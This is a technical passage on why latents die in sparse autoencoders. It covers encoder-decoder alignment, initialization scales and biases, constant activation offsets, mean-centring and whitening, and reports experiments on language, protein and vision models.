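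Some drift of the encoder away from the decoder is useful because latents overlap. Suppose the decoder directions of two latents, $d_1$ and $d_2$, have length one and a dot product of 0.5, and the input is exactly $d_1$. If the second latent's encoder is a copy of $d_2$, its pre-activation is 0.5 and it fires when it shouldn't. The encoder vector $(d_2 - 0.5\,d_1)/0.75$ avoids this, because its dot product with $d_1$ is 0 while its dot product with $d_2$ is still 1.

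Full weight tying, which Cunningham and colleagues used, keeps the encoder equal to the decoder throughout training, so it rules out this correction. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tried full weight tying on dictionaries of 16,384 latents and found fewer dead latents but worse reconstruction.

Their own method is looser. It requires only that $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$ at every step, which the corrected encoder in the example satisfies. Training adjusts a free vector $a_i$, and the encoder is that vector plus whatever multiple of the decoder makes the dot product equal 1:

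$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\; d_i$$

They chose this condition after measuring $w_i \cdot d_i$ in existing dictionaries for three language models. The values clustered near 1 and near 0. Latents with values near 1 were more likely to reappear in a second, separately trained dictionary (correlation 0.65) and were somewhat easier for language models to explain (correlation 0.32).

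The dictionaries in the main comparisons were trained on 50 million tokens, using the small model Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. With 4,096 latents, ReLU and an L1 penalty, about 20% of the latents were dead after standard training and almost none after aligned training. On Pythia, p-annealing, which gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to a count of active latents, left about 27% dead when used alone and almost none when combined with alignment. Aligned training also reduced dead latents in TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, and in a run on 500 million tokens.

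The standard dictionaries probably also started with tied encoder and decoder directions, since this is the default in SAEBench, the benchmark whose protocol Brzozowski and Chung follow. If so, about a fifth of the latents died even though their directions matched at the start, and the gain came from keeping the directions aligned afterwards.

An aligned latent can still die if its encoder bias falls until it never fires, because a latent that never fires gets no gradient. But the constraint prevents one cause of death. In ordinary training, gradient descent can lower the L1 penalty by shrinking an encoder vector or turning it away from its decoder vector. Under the constraint, the encoder's response to its own decoder direction stays at 1. Almost no latents died, which suggests that such changes to the encoder were a common cause of death in these dictionaries, though the experiments cover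 only two fairly small models and far fewer than a million latents.

### Starting lengths

The initial length of the encoder vectors often has no effect on which latents fire at the start of training. With TopK and no encoder biases, making every encoder vector ten times longer doesn't change the ranking of the pre-activations, so the same latents fire. With ReLU and zero biases, a latent fires when its pre-activation is positive, and lengthening its encoder vector doesn't change the sign.

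Gao and colleagues tested an initial length chosen so that the first reconstructions would be as long as the inputs. This did not change the reconstruction error with tied initialization, and slightly increased it with untied initialization.

Length can still matter in a very wide ReLU dictionary, because half of the latents fire at the start and their contributions add up. In its April 2024 recipe, Anthropic copied the decoder into the encoder, set the biases to zero, and gave the vectors a length $s$ between 0.05 and 1, with 0.1 as a reasonable default. For isotropic activations with $d$ dimensions and a dictionary of $m$ latents, the first reconstruction is then roughly

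$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{m\,s^2}{2d}\; x$$

For a language model with 4,096 dimensions and vectors of length 0.1, the first reconstruction is about 0.16 times the input with 131,072 latents and about 41 times the input with 34 million. In the larger case, the squared error is about 1,600 times the input's squared length. Even with vectors of length 0.05, the reconstruction with 34 million latents is 10 times too large.

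Anthropic had noticed that the starting error grows with width and warned that this might cause problems in sufficiently large dictionaries. Dead latents are one possible problem. When the reconstruction is 41 times too large, the error $e$ points in the opposite direction to the input. In this recipe, each latent's decoder direction matches its encoder direction, so the decoder direction of every latent that fires points partly along the input. The first training steps therefore lower the activations of all these latents, and some could stop firing before the overshoot is gone. This may have contributed to the 65% of latents that were dead in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which Templeton and colleagues trained with a version of this recipe, but no published experiment has tested whether it did.

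By January 2025, Anthropic had changed the scaling so that the encoder starts as the decoder multiplied by $d/m$. This factor shrinks as the dictionary widens, which cancels the growth in the formula. The training library described in OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)* instead tries a range of starting lengths and keeps the one with the lowest initial reconstruction error.

### Starting biases

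The smaller encoder makes it harder for latents to pass the JumpReLU threshold, which starts at 0.1 in the January 2025 recipe. In a dictionary of 34 million latents for a model with 4,096 dimensions, the factor $d/m$ is 1/8,192. The decoder vectors start with a length of about 0.58, and Anthropic scales the activations to an average length of $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical pre-activation is about 0.00007 in size before adding the bias. The threshold is 1,400 times higher, so every latent would be dead at the start if the biases were zero.

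Anthropic therefore uses a subset of the data to set each latent's bias so that the latent fires on $10{,}000/m$ of the tokens. About 10,000 latents then fire on each token, whatever the dictionary's width. The table shows the effect on individual latents. Its last column uses the recipe's batch size of 32,768 tokens.

| Latents | Share of tokens on which each latent fires | Average firings per latent in the first batch |
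|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 15.3% | 5,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.95% | 313 |
| 4,194,304 | 0.24% | 78 |
| 33,554,432 | 0.03% | 9.8 |

In the widest dictionary, each latent initially fires on about one token in 3,355, which is often enough for nearly every latent to get a gradient from the first batch. If tokens are independent, the chance that a latent never fires in that batch is about $e^{-9.8}$, or roughly 1,900 latents out of 34 million. Calibration works even for latents that point away from the average activation. Simon and colleagues found such latents dead before training, but a large enough bias lifts their highest pre-activations above the threshold.

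The calibration does not predict how many latents will be alive at the end of training. If such a dictionary finished with an L0 of 300, the upper limit for the Sonnet dictionaries, the average firing rate would have to fall 33-fold during training, to about one token in 112,000. Anthropic makes this change gradual by raising the sparsity coefficient linearly from zero over the entire run, but some latents can still stop firing as the average rate falls.

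There is little evidence that calibration prevents dead latents. Anthropic thinks it is important for this, but did not test every part of the recipe separately or report the fraction of dead latents with and without calibration. The recipe also includes a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which Anthropic found extremely helpful against dead latents, so a low dead fraction under the full recipe could be due more to that penalty than to the biases.

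The initial encoder biases probably matter less under TopK, which compares latents with each other instead of with a fixed threshold. When Gao and colleagues removed the encoder biases from a TopK autoencoder, training took slightly longer but reached the same reconstruction error.

### JumpReLU's unexplained sensitivity

The calibration rule does not work for small dictionaries. With 4,096 latents, its target firing rate of $10{,}000/m$ is 2.44, but a firing rate cannot exceed 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore initialized the biases to zero when they trained JumpReLU dictionaries of this width on SynthSAEBench's artificial data.

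When the threshold and vector length both started at 0.1, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that about 200 of the 4,096 latents, or 5%, were dead. They saw a similar number on GPT-2 small, so the artificial data isn't the cause. Raising both starting values to 0.5 greatly reduced the number, and replacing Anthropic's penalty on silent latents with AuxK reduced it further. They conclude that JumpReLU is very sensitive to its starting conditions, but they don't know why. *Training SAEs*, a guide to the open-source library SAELens, also warns that JumpReLU "may be trickier to train", and the library lets users set the starting threshold.

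If the encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, making the vectors five times longer makes every pre-activation five times larger. The threshold is also five times higher, so with zero biases each latent fires on exactly the same tokens as before. A rise in the number of latents firing at the start therefore doesn't explain the effect of longer vectors.

A more likely explanation is the size of the first training steps relative to the weights. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0003, so early steps typically change each weight by up to about 0.0003. An encoder vector of length 0.1 in 768 dimensions has entries of about 0.0036, so a dozen steps in a consistent direction could overwrite it, along with its match to the decoder. At a length of 0.5, that would take about 60 steps. The higher threshold would also take longer to cross, since a bias drifting by 0.0003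 per step needs about 330 steps to move by 0.1 and about 1,700 to move by 0.5. Training with the original settings but a learning rate five times lower would test this. If step size is the cause, most of the 200 dead latents should disappear.

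## Activations with a large constant offset

In some networks, the activations keep most latents silent from the start, and matching a latent's encoder and decoder directions doesn't help if the latent never fires. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries with the same architecture, hyperparameters and auxiliary loss on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, a network that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3. The researchers trace the difference to a few dimensions of AlphaFold3's activations that hold large values, nearly constant across inputs.

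A dimension with a large constant offset shifts every token's activation by the same amount. Massive activations, by contrast, are outliers that appear only on certain tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that they caused 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models to lie along a single direction, even after the mean was subtracted.

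### The shift and the signal

Let $\mu$ be the mean activation over all tokens. While the biases are still zero, the pre-activation of latent $i$ splits into two parts:

$$p_i = w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every token, and only the signal depends on the input. A latent whose shift is far below zero never fires, while one whose shift is far above zero has a positive pre-activation on every token.

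Suppose one of 768 dimensions always has a value near 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A random encoder vector of length one has entries of about 0.036 in magnitude, so the large dimension typically shifts a latent's pre-activation by about 36, in either direction with equal probability. The other dimensions make the pre-activation vary around this shift with a standard deviation of about 1, and the largest deviation over 100,000 tokens is only about 4.3. A latent's pre-activation can therefore be positive on some tokens and negative on others only if its weight on the large dimension is between about −0.0043 and 0.0043, which is true of about 9% of latents. Half of the rest never have a positive pre-activation, and the other half always have one.

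The offset ratio measures how strongly the shift dominates:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the vector of each dimension's standard deviation, so $\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$ is the total variance. In the example, $\gamma$ is about 36. The offset can also be spread across several dimensions. Ten dimensions with a mean of 316 each give $\mu$ the same length, and so the same $\gamma$, as one dimension with a mean of 1,000.

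### How many latents start out dead

Simon and colleagues use $\gamma$ to derive the share of latents that are dead before training. They assume that encoder vectors have length one and random directions, and that biases are zero. The shift then follows a bell curve across latents, with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Each latent's signal varies across tokens with a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$.

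The latent needs only one token with a large enough signal to fire. Over $N$ tokens, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C$ is the level that one token in $N$ exceeds on average:

$$C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

The function $\Phi(z)$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. For the 100,000 samples that Simon and colleagues use, $C$ is about 4.26. A latent is dead-by-ReLU if even a signal of this size leaves it below zero, which means

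$$w_i \cdot \mu < -C\,\frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Dividing both sides by the standard deviation of the shift gives the share of latents that meet this condition:

$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The number of dimensions cancels, so the same formula applies to AlphaFold3, which has 384 dimensions, and to models with 4,096. As $\gamma$ grows, the rate approaches 50%, because a random direction points away from the mean as often as towards it.

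Under TopK, a latent must also rank among the $k$ largest of $n$ pre-activations on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signal can hardly change their order. Nearly the same $k$ latents win on every token, and the bar for the others is roughly the $k$-th largest shift. In units of the shift's standard deviation, that bar is

$$t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

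A latent is dead if its shift plus the largest signal is still below the bar. The same steps as before then give

$$P(\text{dead under TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

This rate includes the latents that never rise above zero. It approaches $1 - k/n$ as $\gamma$ grows, since only $k$ latents ever fire when $\gamma$ is large enough.

For $\gamma = 5$, $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.85 and $t_k$ is 2.42. The fraction of dead latents is $\Phi(-0.85)$, or about 20%, under the ReLU formula and $\Phi(1.57)$, or about 94%, under the TopK formula. About 1,600 latents never have a positive pre-activation, another 6,100 or so sometimes have one but are never among the 64 largest, and roughly 480 are alive. The table gives the two rates for other offset ratios.

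| Offset ratio γ | Dead-by-ReLU | All dead latents under TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 61% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 50 | 47% | 99% |

The TopK figures in the first two rows are rough, because the approximation is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3. They still suggest that a moderate offset does far more damage under TopK than under plain ReLU.

Sample length matters little. With the more common 10 million tokens, $C$ rises to 5.2, and the rates at $\gamma = 5$ fall from 20% to 15% and from 94% to 92%.

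The formulas also assume that each latent's signal follows a bell curve, but real activations sometimes have heavier tails. At layer 29 of ESM3, a language model trained on proteins, the largest signal over 100,000 samples was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.26 for a bell curve. A latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations therefore fires occasionally on this layer, although the formula predicts that it is dead. With $\gamma = 8$, replacing 4.26 with 8 lowers the predicted dead-by-ReLU rate from 30% to 16%. On some layers of ESM3 and the related model ESM2-650M, Simon and colleagues found 5% to 15% fewer dead-by-ReLU latents than predicted. They could identify these layers in advance from the kurtosis of the activations, which measures how heavy the tails are.

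### Tests on real activations

The researchers used artificial activations so that they could set $\gamma$ directly. The share of dead latents always rose with $\gamma$, and the dead-by-ReLU rates closely followed the formula. The curves were the same whether the researchers changed $\gamma$ through the mean or through the variation around it. The relationship also held for dictionaries 10 to 100 times as wide as the input and for $k$ from 5 to 100.

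They then measured initial death rates at 454 layers of 19 models of text, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU latents and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK latents, where 1 would mean that both rank the layers in the same order. They had not fitted the formulas to these layers. However, only 87 of the 454 layers come from text models, namely GPT-2, two small Pythia models and two versions of ModernBERT. None of these models is close in size to Claude 3 Sonnet or Llama-3.1-8B.

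The correlations depend on how one measures $\gamma$. Simon and colleagues first apply LayerNorm to each token, which subtracts the average of the token's own entries and rescales the result to a standard size. With biases at zero, a token's size has no effect on which latents fire, because doubling the token doubles every pre-activation and leaves the ranking unchanged. But tokens much larger than the rest inflate $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ and make the raw ratio too small. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, the normalized ratio was typically 5.3 times the raw one. With the raw ratio, the correlation across that model's layers had the wrong sign (−0.61).

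AlphaFold3 fits the theory well. Its offset ratio is about 15, for which the TopK formula gives 98% dead latents, and about 98% were dead at the start of training. Without AuxK, 98% were still dead after training, so the 72% in the opening comparison includes some help from this auxiliary loss. According to the paper's lay summary, 50% to 95% of latents are usually dead for many networks, especially in biology and vision.

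For each text model tested, some settings produced a dictionary with no dead latents after training. However, at layer 11 of GPT-2, 32.7% of latents were dead at initialization. Training can revive dead latents, so a low count after training doesn't rule out a high count at the start.

The offset can also vary widely within one model. With the same dictionary settings across layers, more than 80% of latents were dead in ESM3's early layers and fewer than 20% in its later ones.

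OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* reports that about 80% of latents were dead from the start in TopK dictionaries trained on Bird-MAE, a model of birdsong. Across 300,000 activation vectors, one of the 1,024 dimensions ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. The large value first appeared in the output of the model's first feed-forward block. Later blocks were unaffected because each one reads the residual stream through a LayerNorm whose learned weight for this dimension was close to zero. The group fixed the problem by training the dictionaries on the activations after this LayerNorm.

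LayerNorm without learned weights would not have removed the offset. In the earlier example with one dimension at 1,000, the average of a token's 768 entries is only 1.3. Subtracting it leaves the large entry at about 999, and the rescaling shrinks all entries by the same factor, so the offset ratio is still about 36.

### Revival and the slow bias

The pre-encoder bias can remove the offset by learning the mean, but Simon and colleagues found that this takes a very long time when the offset is large. On artificial activations with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps (about 8 billion samples).

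Latents that are dead only because they never rank in the top $k$ recover much sooner, within about 200,000 steps at $\gamma = 20$. At the start, the latents that point most strongly along the mean are in the top $k$ on every token, and they quickly learn to reconstruct the mean. Their decoder directions have unit length, so they need large activations to do this, which raises the threshold for entering the top $k$. Once they fully reconstruct the mean, their activations shrink and the threshold drops sharply. Latents that had always ranked just below the top $k$ then begin to fire.

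The shared bias plays almost no part in the bar's collapse, which happened at about the same time in the frozen-bias experiment as in normal training. The permanently negative latents, by contrast, depend entirely on the bias. In normal training, each one's highest pre-activation rose slowly towards zero as the bias learned the mean, but it stayed flat for the whole run when the bias was frozen.

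The bias covers less of the distance to the mean when $\gamma$ is larger. When $\gamma$ was 5 or less, it covered about 99% of the distance within 200,000 steps. At $\gamma = 20$ it had covered about 90% after 2 million steps, and at 30 or more only 50% to 70%.

The bias learns slowly partly because changing it has less effect than changing an encoder weight by the same amount. If one dimension of the input is always 1,000, changing an encoder weight on that dimension by 0.001 moves the pre-activation by 1, while changing the bias by 0.001 moves the input by only 0.001. The living latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean long before the bias does. After that, little reconstruction error remains along the mean, so the bias gets only a weak gradient. To test this second effect, Simon and colleagues froze all the latents at $\gamma = 20$, which left the bias as the only way to reduce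 the error. The bias then reached about 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps, compared with about 87% after a million steps when the latents were also learning.

The offset ratio $\gamma$ predicts how many latents start out dead, but not how long they take to revive, which also depends on the absolute length of the mean. ESM3's layer 9 and AlphaFold3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of latents start out dead on both. But the mean has a length of about 500 in ESM3 and about 80,000 in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 83% of latents were dead on ESM3 and 98% on AlphaFold3.

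By a rough estimate, the bias would need millions of steps to reach the mean of AlphaFold3's activations. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest in the study's sweep, Adam can move each entry of the bias by at most about 100 in 100,000 steps. If the mean were spread evenly over AlphaFold3's 384 dimensions, each entry would have to move by about 4,100, which would take at least 4 million steps. An offset concentrated in a few dimensions would take longer. In the actual runs, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance to the mean after 100,000 steps.

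This suggests that dividing all the activations by a constant might help, since it shortens the distance without changing $\gamma$. Consistent with this, LayerNorm followed by rescaling reduced the dead fraction from about 75% to about 20% at ESM3's layer 24, where $\gamma$ is about 8. But the resulting dictionary captured fewer known protein concepts than one trained on the untreated activations.

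### New deaths during the collapse, and what AuxK does about them

When the TopK bar collapses, some latents also die, because the same training pressure that shrinks the activations pushes them below zero and into the dead-by-ReLU group. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. In their runs on artificial data, it is rare at a low $\gamma$ but cancels nearly all of the revival at a high one. The table gives the changes in percentage points over the period when the bar fell fastest.

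| γ | Fall in dead-by-TopK | Rise in dead-by-ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 52 | 15 |
| 30 | 32 | 31 |

At $\gamma = 20$, new deaths offset about half of the revival. New deaths also offset revival on layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, where the dead-by-TopK share fell by 79 points and the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 76. Most of the dictionary had moved from a state it could leave quickly to one it could not, yet the total dead share barely changed.

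AuxK reduces these new deaths by giving a gradient to dead latents with positive pre-activations, which helps keep those pre-activations above zero while the threshold falls. With AuxK, there was almost no collateral death up to a $\gamma$ of 20, but at 30 it was as common as without AuxK.

At each of five offset ratios between 8 and 50, the bias approached the mean at nearly the same pace with and without AuxK. AuxK therefore helps most at a moderate $\gamma$, where many of the lasting deaths happen during the collapse. At a high $\gamma$, most dead-by-ReLU latents have been dead since initialization, and AuxK can't revive them. At ESM3's layer 24, AuxK lowered the dead fraction from about 75% to about 25%, where it levelled off.

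The effect of AuxK is less settled. In their introduction, Simon and colleagues write that AuxK speeds up the revival of latents that lose the TopK competition, but in their experiment at $\gamma = 20$ those latents revived at about the same pace with and without it. Their results at $\gamma = 40$ also differ between setups, so $\gamma$ alone doesn't determine whether AuxK works. In one setup, AuxK brought the dead count close to zero after about 800,000 steps. In a sweep over learning rates with 8,192 latents, more than 84% were dead with AuxK at every rate but the highest.

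### Latents that an offset kills after the start

Simon and colleagues conclude that a large offset kills latents at initialization. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, found that it can also kill latents that start out alive. Norton trained ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2, with eight latents per input dimension, for 20,000 steps. To raise the offset, he moved all activations along the direction of their mean while keeping their overall size fixed. He counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero on 400,000 held-out tokens.

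The table compares the dead fractions after training at a learning rate of 0.001 with the initial rates the ReLU formula gives for a sample of this length. Norton computed $\gamma$ without normalizing each token, so his values aren't directly comparable with those of Simon and colleagues.

| Offset | γ | Formula, before training | Measured, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean removed | 0 | 0% | 0.0% |
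| Unaltered | 0.9 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Doubled | 1.8 | 0.6% | 22.8% |
| Four times | 3.6 | 10% | 83.7% |
| Eight times | 7.2 | 26% | 99.1% |

Initial death can't explain the last two rows, because the ReLU formula never exceeds 50%. Norton also checked directly and found that most latents that ended up dead had been alive at the start. At four and eight times the original offset, most of them were dead by step 50. A likely reason is that when all inputs share a large component, each training step moves a latent's pre-activation in the same direction on every token. The latent can then go from firing on many tokens to firing on none within a few steps.

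The sparsity penalty complicates this result. Norton held the overall size of the activations fixed, so a larger offset shrank the part that varies and made the penalty stronger relative to it. He repeated the experiment with a penalty matched to the varying part and again with no penalty. In both cases the dead fraction was still higher at eight times GPT-2's original offset than at the original offset, but it did not rise at every step in between. Without a penalty, many latents were dead even at the original offset, and Norton could not explain why.

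His short runs on one layer of one model show that the initialization formulas can greatly underestimate the final share of dead latents in a ReLU dictionary, but they don't show how common these later deaths are. Even GPT-2's ordinary offset mattered at a higher learning rate. At 0.003, 40.7% of latents were dead with the mean left in and 0.5% with it removed.

### Subtracting the mean

Mean-centring removes the shift, either by subtracting $\mu$ from the activations beforehand or, equivalently, by initialising the pre-encoder bias to $\mu$. At initialisation, each latent's pre-activation is then $w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$, which varies around zero. Using the bias adds no computation at run time, since the encoder subtracts it anyway.

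Without any auxiliary loss, centring reduced the initial dead fraction from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. At ESM3's layer 24, the dead fraction stayed near zero throughout training. Centring had little effect on GPT-2 and Pythia, which have low offset ratios. It also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. On artificial data with $\gamma = 40$, fewer than 6% of latents were dead at every learning rate across a hundredfold range.

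The choice of centre matters in a few models. In DINOv3 and ModernBERT, a small number of tokens with extreme activations pull the mean away from where most tokens lie. Simon and colleagues recommend subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, because extreme tokens affect it much less. At layer 16 of ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead at the start with no centring, 89% after subtracting the mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median. On 15 of the 19 models, the two centres nearly coincide, so either works.

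To check whether the revived latents had learned anything, the researchers used 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. They counted the concepts that at least one latent detected with an F1 score above 0.7, which requires both few misses and few false alarms. They trained the dictionaries on ESM3's layer 24 with $k = 16$.

| Latents | Concepts, uncentred | Concepts, centred |
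|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary with 2,048 latents captured 100 concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one with 8,192. The wider dictionary had more latents that could match each concept, but most of them were probably dead. In a separate comparison at $k = 64$, only about 1,400 of 8,192 uncentred latents were alive, fewer than the 2,048 in the smaller dictionary. Much of the gain from centring may therefore come from having more live latents.

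Centring helped more clearly on artificial data, where the true features were known. For each true feature, the researchers found the most similar latent by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. The average similarity was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. Centring also cut the reconstruction error roughly tenfold.

Researchers had used centring before, though not consistently. Bricken and colleagues started the shared bias at the mean activation, and Gao and colleagues centred their activations, saying only that it helps training. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe dropped centring, and the autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had no shared bias that could have learned the mean during training.

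Even so, an offset at initialization can't explain why 65% of the latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary were dead. The ReLU formula doesn't depend on dictionary width, and all three dictionaries used the same layer, so the offset should have left about the same share of latents dead at the start in each. Only about 2% of latents in the smallest dictionary were dead after training, so the offset accounts for at most about 2% of the latents in the largest, unless it also killed latents later, as in Norton's experiment.

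Centring also helps ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, but less reliably. With JumpReLU, it reduced the dead fraction on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 67.7% to zero. It also left no dead latents on AlphaFold3, but more than 640 latents were active at once, ten times the target, so the dictionary was no longer very sparse. A strong enough L1 penalty can undo the benefit. In a centred ReLU dictionary on Stable Diffusion 3.5, no latents were dead at the start, but about 80% died during training at the highest penalty tested.

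Simon and colleagues limit their main claims to TopK dictionaries trained on the residual stream, and they don't know why some networks develop much larger offsets than others. Under TopK, removing the offset is not always enough to prevent dead latents. On Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 73% of latents were still dead at initialization after centring, because nearly all of the remaining variation lay in 4 of its 4,096 directions.

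## Low-rank activations and competition between latents

Subtracting the mean centers the activations at the origin but leaves the shape of their distribution unchanged. If they vary along only a few directions, as they do in Evo1, a latent can have positive pre-activations on half of all tokens without ranking among the $k$ largest on any of them.

### Why a few directions leave most latents unselected

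Principal components describe the shape of the activations. They are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variance lies along each. Write $v_j$ for component $j$ and $\lambda_j$ for the variance along it. With centred activations, the pre-activation of latent $i$ has this variance across tokens:

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i) = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(w_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

At initialization $w_i$ is random, so the sum depends on how much of $w_i$ happens to lie along the strong components. If 1,000 of 4,096 components are equally strong and the rest are negligible, the random differences average out, and the variances of different latents typically differ by only about 4%. With four strong components, the variances differ by about 70%, so some latents have much larger pre-activations than others before training starts.

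In the limiting case, all the variance lies along one component $v$, and each pre-activation is $(w_i \cdot v)(x \cdot v)$. The $k$ latents with the largest $w_i \cdot v$ rank highest on every token where $x \cdot v$ is positive, and the $k$ with the smallest rank highest on every token where it is negative. At most $2k$ latents can therefore ever fire. With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, the limit is 128, so at least 98.4% are dead.

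Effective rank puts a number on how many directions the activations really use. Let $\sigma_j$ be the $j$-th singular value of the centred data, which is proportional to the standard deviation along component $j$. Then

$$q_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_m \sigma_m}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\Big)$$

The result is $d$ if all $d$ directions vary equally, and 1 if only one varies. Wang and colleagues use this version. Simon and colleagues replace the singular values with the variances $\lambda_j$, which gives more weight to the strongest directions and so a lower number. For example, if four of 100 directions have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, the effective rank is 69 using singular values and 12 using variances. Figures from the two papers therefore aren't comparable.

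### Evo1 and whitening

Four directions hold 99% of the variance at Evo1's middle layer, and the effective rank is about 3. Simon and colleagues found that 96% of latents were dead at initialization without centring and 73% with it. After centring, all the dead latents were dead because their pre-activations never ranked in the top k, not because they were always negative. Training revived some of them, but about 58% of the dictionary was still dead at the end.

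The median pre-activation variance of the live latents was 2.9 times that of the dead ones, as the formula would suggest, but the two groups overlapped. A latent with moderate variance can be dead because it follows the same pattern as a stronger latent, so its peaks always coincide with higher ones. A weaker latent can stay alive if it peaks on tokens where the strongest latents have only moderate pre-activations.

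Evo1 is the worst of the 19 models in the study, but a few others have the same problem in their early layers. The table gives the fraction of latents that are dead at initialization, after centring, for the worst layer of each of eight models.

| Model and layer | Effective rank as a share of dimensions | Dead after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 73.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12% | 23.5% |
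| ESM2-3B, layer 1 | 1.22% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.30% | 2.3% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44% | 20.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 1.80% | 0.0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13% | 1.0% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 45.53% | 0.0% |

Simon and colleagues conclude that centring is not enough when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimensions. Their results only partly support this. Every layer where many latents stay dead after centring is below 2%, but so are three layers where centring leaves almost no dead latents, including those from DINOv2-L and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The text models all have an effective rank of about 20% or more, and none has dead latents at initialization once the activations are centred.

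PCA whitening removes the inequality between directions. It rotates the centred activations so that each coordinate is one principal component, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$x' = D^{-1/2} E^{\top} (x - \mu)$$

The columns of $E$ are the principal components, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of their variances. After whitening, every direction has variance 1, so all random latents of the same length have the same pre-activation variance. Whitening reduced the initial dead fraction to zero on every model in the study, including Evo1.

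A graded version of the experiment makes a stronger case that unequal variances caused the dead latents. The researchers replaced each variance $\lambda_j$ with $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the data unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ is full whitening. On Evo1, the dead fraction fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose and reached zero at about 0.6. At that point, a direction that originally had 1,000 times the variance of another still has 16 times as much, so the variances don't have to be equal for every latent to fire. Rescaling the original coordinates to equal variance, without the rotation, only reduced the dead fraction from 73% to 49%, because the coordinates were still correlated.

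But whitening can change what the autoencoder learns to reconstruct. If the loss uses whitened activations, an error along a formerly tiny direction counts as much as an error along a large one. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, avoid this by reversing the whitening before they compute the reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the share of variance that their TopK dictionaries explained still fell from 0.837 to 0.794, but the average accuracy of classifying text with the best single latent for a labelled concept rose from 0.754 to 0.809.

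### Attention outputs in language models

Low rank is milder in language models and occurs mainly in attention outputs, which are added to the residual stream. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of about 2,500 for attention outputs and 3,600 for the residual stream, out of 4,096 dimensions. They excluded tokens whose activations had unusually large norms, so massive activations should have little effect on these figures.

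The model also needs a smaller share of the directions in attention outputs than in the residual stream to predict text well. When the attention outputs at this layer were replaced with their projection onto the strongest 39% of components, the model recovered 99% of the text-prediction performance lost by deleting them. Reaching the same level for the residual stream took 97% of the components.

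Activations are low-rank partly because of how attention works. Each attention block has many parallel heads, and each head writes into a small subspace. The dimensions of these subspaces add up to exactly the model's dimension, so any overlap between them leaves some directions unused. The matrix that combines the heads then shrinks the weak directions further.

The paper's appendix contains exceptions to its claim that the low rank of attention outputs is universal. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the effective rank is 1,122 for attention outputs and 990 for the residual stream. On computer code, the residual stream of Qwen3-8B also has a lower effective rank than the attention outputs (2,000 versus 2,410).

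In LlamaScope, the dictionaries with the most dead latents are those trained on the activations with the lowest effective rank.

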